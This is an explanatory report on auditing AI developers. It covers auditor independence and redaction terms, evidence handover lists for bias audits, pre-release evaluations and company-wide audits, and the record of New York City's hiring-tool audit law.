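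Critics object that readers must take the conclusion on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, and a table shows which important evidence they could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently cannot assess it because most of it is hidden.

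More broadly, SE Gyges (2026) doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, and argues that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest but doesn't resolve these other problems.

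The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. The charge that METR can't be a meaningful check at all fits less well with what METR has published. Besides the October review, METR found in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) released both its original review and the version it updated after Anthropic agreed to revise the report, with an appendix showing readers what had changed.

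OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol gave it the legal right to block METR's conclusions. The terms worked because of goodwill, as the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. Because OpenAI still had that right, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. Anthropic's new terms for METR's embedded team come closer to this. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms for the November assessment were looser, letting Anthropic redact anything non-public.

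A developer and auditor could write the following into their contract before work starts:

- The developer has ten working days to correct facts and request redactions, after which the auditor may publish.
- The developer can redact only information in listed categories, and must name the category each time.
- The auditor decides the conclusions, and may state whether they depend on redacted evidence and whether that evidence made the developer look better or worse.
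- If they disagree about a redaction, a third person whom both sides have already approved reads the passage and decides.
- If the developer ends the audit early, the auditor may publish that fact, the date and a list of the requests still outstanding.

Developers are likely to resist the last term most, because an auditor could threaten to publish in order to win an argument about scope. Limiting the announcement to only dates and outstanding requests would reduce that risk, and customers would still learn that the audit never finished.

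## A worked handover list for three audits

Several organisations have already written down what auditors should ask for, so a developer preparing for an audit can base its handover list on that guidance.

### Lists that auditors already use

National audit offices, which check the work of governments, produced one of the earliest lists. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a guide to auditing machine learning in 2020, and Brazil's office has since joined them. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* says the current version covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, change control and live operation. The British office's earlier post, *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, describes the auditors' concerns that developers often concentrate on improving one numerical score and neglect fairness and legal compliance,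 and that public bodies may buy a model without knowing how to maintain it.

Some of the most useful questions need little technical knowledge. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom suggests asking whether the project had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants have left. A more expert auditor can use the code and the hardware and software records to check whether the results are reproducible, or compare the chosen model with alternatives.

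The Office of the Auditor General of Norway drew on the guide and a Dutch one to write the questions in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, for its own audit of government AI. The questions also cover bought-in systems, for example whether the supplier has agreed to provide logging, backups and change control. The auditors rate each answer low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) and calculate a percentage for each ethical principle. This makes systems easy to compare, but a system that meets nine out of ten requirements scores 90% even if the one it fails is the most important.

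*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue written for Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The assessor starts with a profile of what the application does and how it is built, then examines fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. For each, the assessor looks for protective measures in the data, the AI component, the software around it and its daily operation. A vendor that balanced its training data but planned no monitoring would have an obvious gap in daily operation.

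The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is more specific about evidence. The auditor obtains an inventory of every model the company developed or modified during the period and compares it with training logs and deployment systems. For a sample of those models, the auditor asks for security test reports and proof that staff fixed the reported weaknesses. In many other steps, the auditor only confirms that a policy or process exists, so a developer could satisfy them with documents its staff never read.

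The assurance company Resaro warns about such manuals. Its *The Full Inventory* lists 13 things to examine: four in how an organisation manages AI, six in the technology and three in the effects on people. For each, the auditor asks whether it exists, whether it is good enough and whether anyone keeps it up to date. The evidence about effects includes complaints, surveys of workers and records of staff overruling the system. Lists of technical items easily omit this evidence, even though a rejected applicant may notice a fault before any engineer.

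Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write about internal auditors, who report to the company's board and should in principle be able to see everything. They sort information into four types:

- structural, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes;
- procedural, such as system documentation and test methods;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
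- technical, such as model weights, logs and test results.

They also pair each piece of evidence with a test. The auditor checks a safety policy by looking for an occasion when it stopped or changed a release, and checks board minutes for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. Outside auditors can use the same tests, even if they see fewer documents.

All these lists cover data, testing and what happens after launch, but they are less helpful on how much of each item a particular audit needs. Gomez and colleagues come closest, because they match each type of information to types of audit and suggest how to protect it. But their evidence table, Resaro's inventory and the Norwegian questions all omit a signed management statement and the time and computing power an outside auditor will need.

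### One developer, three lists

Suppose a company called Alder trains general-purpose models and sells a hiring tool that runs on one of them. It faces three audits, and works backwards from the claim in each:

- **Bias audit of the hiring tool:** "Last year the tool selected every group of applicants at no less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group."
- **Four-week evaluation before a release:** "Our new model cannot break into a well-defended company network, even with its safeguards off."
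- **Six-month audit of the whole company, at AAL-2:** "We followed our safety policy for every model last year, including those that only our staff use."

In the table, "confidential" means the whole audit team may read an item under a non-disclosure agreement. "Restricted" means only named auditors may see the item, on Alder's premises or machines. The last column refers to the new model's system card.

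| Item | Bias audit | Four-week evaluation | Company audit | Who holds it | Confidentiality | How the auditor checks it | In the system card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use limits | Hiring tool | New model | Every product and internal use | Product managers | Public; internal uses confidential | Tries forbidden uses; reads sales material | Yes, for public uses |
| Inventory of models and systems | Versions of the tool; each employer's cut-off score | Versions of the new model | Everything, including research models | Infrastructure team; employers | Confidential | Compares it with training logs and computing records | No |
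| Individual results | Every applicant's outcome | All transcripts of Alder's hacking tests | Random samples from many tests | Employers; test team | Restricted | Recalculates the totals | Totals only |
| Applicants' race and sex | Every applicant, including unknowns | None | None | Employers | Restricted | Compares a sample with application forms | No |
| Excluded cases | All, with reasons | Failed, stopped and repeated runs | Samples | Data and test teams | Confidential | Applies the exclusion rules to the raw records | Rarely |
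| Training data | None | Sources; any overlap with test questions | Samples; filtering records | Data team | Restricted | Searches for test questions and banned material | Broad sources |
| Access to the model | None | Safeguards off; raw reasoning; further training | The same, for all key models, plus safeguards on | Infrastructure team | Restricted | Compares its answers with the released model's | No |
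| Safeguards | None | How to switch them off | Design, test results and known weaknesses | Safety team | Restricted | Attacks them | Summary |
| Change log | Changes to scoring and cut-offs | Changes since the tested version | All entries for key systems; samples for others | Engineers | Confidential | Compares it with automatic records | No |
| Incident history | Complaints about unfair rejection | Incidents involving hacking | Whole register, with near misses | Support and safety teams | Restricted | Traces sampled tickets to the register | Selected cases |
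| Decision records | Who chose the default cut-off, and why | Danger threshold, with its date | Minutes, approvals and objections | Safety committee; board | Restricted | Compares dates; interviews those present | Conclusions only |
| Computing records | None | None | Use by each project | Infrastructure and finance teams | Restricted | Compares them with invoices | Rarely |
| Earlier outside audits | Last year's bias audit | Other outside tests of this model | All, with proof of corrections | Compliance team | Confidential | Asks the earlier auditors | Some findings |
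| Interviews | Whoever assembled the data | Test engineers | Safety, security, policy and product staff | Staff the auditor chooses | Confidential | Looks for records that support the answers | No |
| Signed statement | No applicants left out | The tested model is the one for release | No undeclared models or incidents | Responsible manager; chief executive | Confidential | Makes spot checks | No |
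| Time and resources | Two weeks; help from a data analyst | 20 working days; computing budget; a coordinator | Six months; desks; a computing budget | Set out in the contract | Public | Reports any shortfall | Sometimes |

Only the intended-use limits are likely to appear in the card in a form the auditor can use directly. The fields for those limits, the change log and the incident history are as described earlier.

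For the bias audit, employers rather than Alder hold the most important records, which show who applied, who got through and what sex and race applicants reported. Alder therefore needs its customers' agreement before the audit starts. Responsibility for the tool may also be divided. The EDPB's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), written for data protection audits, notes that one AI product may include several systems and that one system may include several algorithms. In Alder's tool, one component might read CVs and another score them, while each employer sets its own cut-off.

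If access for further training arrives a week late, the evaluator loses a quarter of the four-week evaluation. Alder could count the four weeks from the day the evaluator successfully repeats one of Alder's own tests, since that would show that the accounts, tools and instructions work.

The evaluator will also want the prompts and settings that gave Alder its best results. A model may fail a task only because the prompt suits it badly, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a paper by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI testing bodies. The paper says evaluators looking for the limit of a model's abilities should keep adjusting the prompt and record what each change did. If a program grades the answers, they should compare its grades with people's on a sample. The paper leaves tests of agents to other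 guides, so for a hacking test Alder must also provide the software that lets its model use tools.

For the company audit, Alder has to plan for the auditors' workload as well as its own. In a sample plan for internal auditors, Gomez and colleagues set aside 100 days for tests of hacking ability, 100 for safety filters and 80 for incident response. If those are one person's working days, five auditors would need about 11 weeks for these three topics alone. The plan is only an illustration, but at that pace an auditor who promises to cover the whole company in a month would probably rely heavily on summaries.

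### How one formula determines the data

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies the calculation for a bias audit. It forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The rules, hosted by American Legal Publishing, disqualify auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the vendor or employer.

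The central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose one employer used Alder's tool on 900 applicants:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.67 |

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. But Alder's own claim includes a minimum, and on these figures the claim is false. The tool would have had to select 96 women, 16 more than it did, to reach 0.8.

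Whether a tool passes depends on the formula as well as the data. Earlier examples used a different criterion, a gap of less than two percentage points. A tool that selected 3% of men and 2% of women would meet that criterion with a gap of one point, but its impact ratio would again be 0.67. A vendor that picks its criterion after seeing the results could therefore nearly always find one it passes.

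Alder could calculate the impact ratio from the two percentages alone, but the auditor needs the counts behind them. With 900 applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000 if the tool treated men and women alike. With only a few dozen applicants, the same percentages would be very weak evidence that the tool treated them differently.

The auditor also needs each applicant's race and sex in the same record. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires rates for the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers report to the federal government. These include combinations, such as Black women, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. Suppose a tool selects 35 of 100 white women, 25 of 100 white men, 25 of 100 Black women and 35 of 100 Black men.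 Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants are all selected at a rate of 30%, so separate tables for sex and race would show ratios of 1. But the ratio for Black women and for white men is 25/35, or 0.71.

Some applicants won't state their sex or race. The law excludes them from the ratios but requires the audit to report how many were excluded. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. If 100 more people applied to the employer without stating their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 80/500, if none were selected, to 180/500, if all were. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio would lie between 0.53 and 1.20, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the employer selected women at a lower or higher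 rate than men.

Alder can narrow that range by also supplying the outcomes for those 100 people. Suppose the tool selected 25 of them. In the worst case for women, all 75 rejected applicants are women and none of the 25 selected are, which gives women a selection rate of 80/475 and a ratio of 0.56. In the best case, the rate is 105/425 and the ratio is 0.82. The auditor still could not be sure that the true ratio was below 0.8, but could say that it would reach 0.8 only under extreme assumptions.

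If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the law requires a comparison of the share of each group that scored above the median, so the auditor needs every score. But an employer might interview only the top 5%, and two groups can have equal shares above the median while very few people from one of them reach the top 5%. The auditor should therefore also ask for the cut-off each employer actually used, even though the law's formula does not use it.

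### What happened under New York's law

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits that employers had to publish. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

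The small number of audits doesn't necessarily mean that many employers are breaking the law. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study that called the situation "null compliance", because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. Checking an employer's claim that the law doesn't apply would require records of how recruiters used the scores, which nobody has to publish.

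The audits that did appear had serious gaps:

- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included.
- 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Allowing for missing data in the way described above, 70% of the individual ratios could have been below 0.8. That falls to 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.
- 54% had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.
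- 86% gave no date for the tool's first use, although the law requires one.

The source of the data was often a problem too. Auditors may combine records from several employers, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will usually produce fair-looking results regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

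Some companies still drew broad conclusions from these audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a public archive of audits, a standard format and a version number for each tool. The version number would help most with comparisons over time, because without it nobody can tell whether a ratio changed because the tool was changed.

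The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. Department officials had also not followed their own workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and plans to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

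A thin file can be risky for a developer. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, and DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law. Other rules also require more than a ratio. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), so Alder may have to explain why the tool selected fewer women, which the New York formula does not show.

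### What to withhold or narrow

For the bias audit, Alder and its customers should remove names, addresses and CVs from the data but keep a record for every applicant. The auditor doesn't need those details to calculate an impact ratio, and the employer can replace each name with a random number. Leaving out applicants would weaken the audit. If the auditor received a random tenth of the 900 records, with 8 of 40 women and 15 of 50 men selected, a gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* simulated bias audits and similarly found that poor access prevented some and limited the value of others.

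Race and sex are the most sensitive columns, and the audit is impossible without them. Norway's auditors reject the argument that a tool is fair because it doesn't use them, since other details in an application can reveal the same information. A trusted third party could match the sensitive columns to the outcomes and give the auditor only the combined file. In the published summary, the employer may have to merge or leave out very small groups so that colleagues can't identify the one person in a category who was rejected. The law allows auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor should still see those records.

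Alder can also withhold the model's weights and training data from this audit, because the claim concerns only what the tool did last year.

In the four-week evaluation, Alder should keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator run further training there. It can withhold the exact thresholds of its filters, because they would help an attacker and don't affect what the model can do with the filters off. It can also leave out its other unreleased models, provided the report states that the evaluator did not test them. It may be better for Alder to withhold its own scores until the evaluator has recorded theirs, because an evaluator who expects a low score may stop testing too soon. Alder should still provide its test methods and settings on the first day.

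The evaluator should withhold some material too, including its private test questions. If the model writes a working attack, the evaluator should keep it on Alder's restricted machines and describe it in the report only in general terms.

The company audit has the longest list, so it involves the most material to protect. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving general auditors access to policies and governance documents, while technical specialists examine weights and details of security incidents in an environment that prevents copying. For encryption keys or newly discovered security flaws, they would require the specialist to come to the company's headquarters. Alder could limit access further by showing that the keys are well protected without revealing them.

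Some personal and legal material should stay out of the company audit too. Alder can remove users' names from sampled conversations, withhold its lawyers' advice and protect the identity of staff who raised concerns in confidence. The auditor still needs to know what those concerns were, because a list of releases with every objection removed would make it look as if Alder had followed its safety policy even if it hadn't.

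Board minutes are harder to share because the same page may cover a safety decision and a planned takeover of another company. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to have unredacted minutes, and consider governance documents the clearest case for unrestricted access because these documents pose relatively little security risk. Alder could reasonably black out the takeover in the wider team's copies if one senior auditor first reads the full page and confirms that the redaction removes nothing about safety.
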